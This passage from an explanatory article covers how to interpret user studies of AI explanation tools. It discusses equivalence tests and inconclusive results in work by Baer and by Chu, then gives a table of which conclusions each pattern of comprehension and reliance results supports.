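Baer and colleagues used a one-sided version of this approach. They ran an ordinary test for a drop in accuracy, then tested whether they could rule out a drop of ten percentage points, or two more mistakes in twenty. Together, the tests allow four verdicts: a meaningful reduction, a small but detectable one, no meaningful difference, or an inconclusive result. Reducing the overlap from 70 to 55 percent made no meaningful difference. Reducing it from 100 to 85 percent lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. That drop was not significant (p = 0.059), but they could not rule out a ten-point drop either, so they called the comparison inconclusive, where many papers would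 have reported "no effect".

Several results on whether explanations make people use a model more are inconclusive. In the age-guessing experiment, for instance, Chu and colleagues found that real heatmaps did not significantly change how closely people followed the model. But their confidence interval included a shift of up to 1.08 years closer to the model's guess, which they describe as a sizable effect.

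### What different results justify

The table assumes the company assigned people to conditions at random and chose its measures and margin in advance. "Flat" means an equivalence test ruled out a change as large as the margin.

| Result | What the company can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension up, use flat | The tool explains the model but doesn't meaningfully change use in this setting | That the tool is worthless, since people may be following better recommendations and rejecting worse ones |
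| Comprehension up, no significant change in use, wide interval | The tool explains the model | Anything about its effect on use |
| Felt understanding up, comprehension flat | People feel better informed | That they understand the model, or that understanding caused any rise in use |
| Comprehension up, use up | The explanation increased both | That comprehension caused the increase in use, or that decisions improved |
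| Reliance up on right and wrong outputs alike | The explanation makes the model more persuasive | That people can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones |
| Reliance down on wrong outputs, flat on right ones | The explanation helps people reject errors | That it has failed because total use fell |
| First use up, share of the whole group still using the tool after six months flat | The explanation gets people to try the tool | That it produces lasting adoption |
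| Use up with the explanation, and equally with performance information | Either kind of information increases use | That people needed to know how the model works |
| Explanation increases use only alongside an endorsement, with a significant interaction | The explanation works better with an endorsement in this setting | That the endorsement would work without the explanation, or that another colleague's would do as well |
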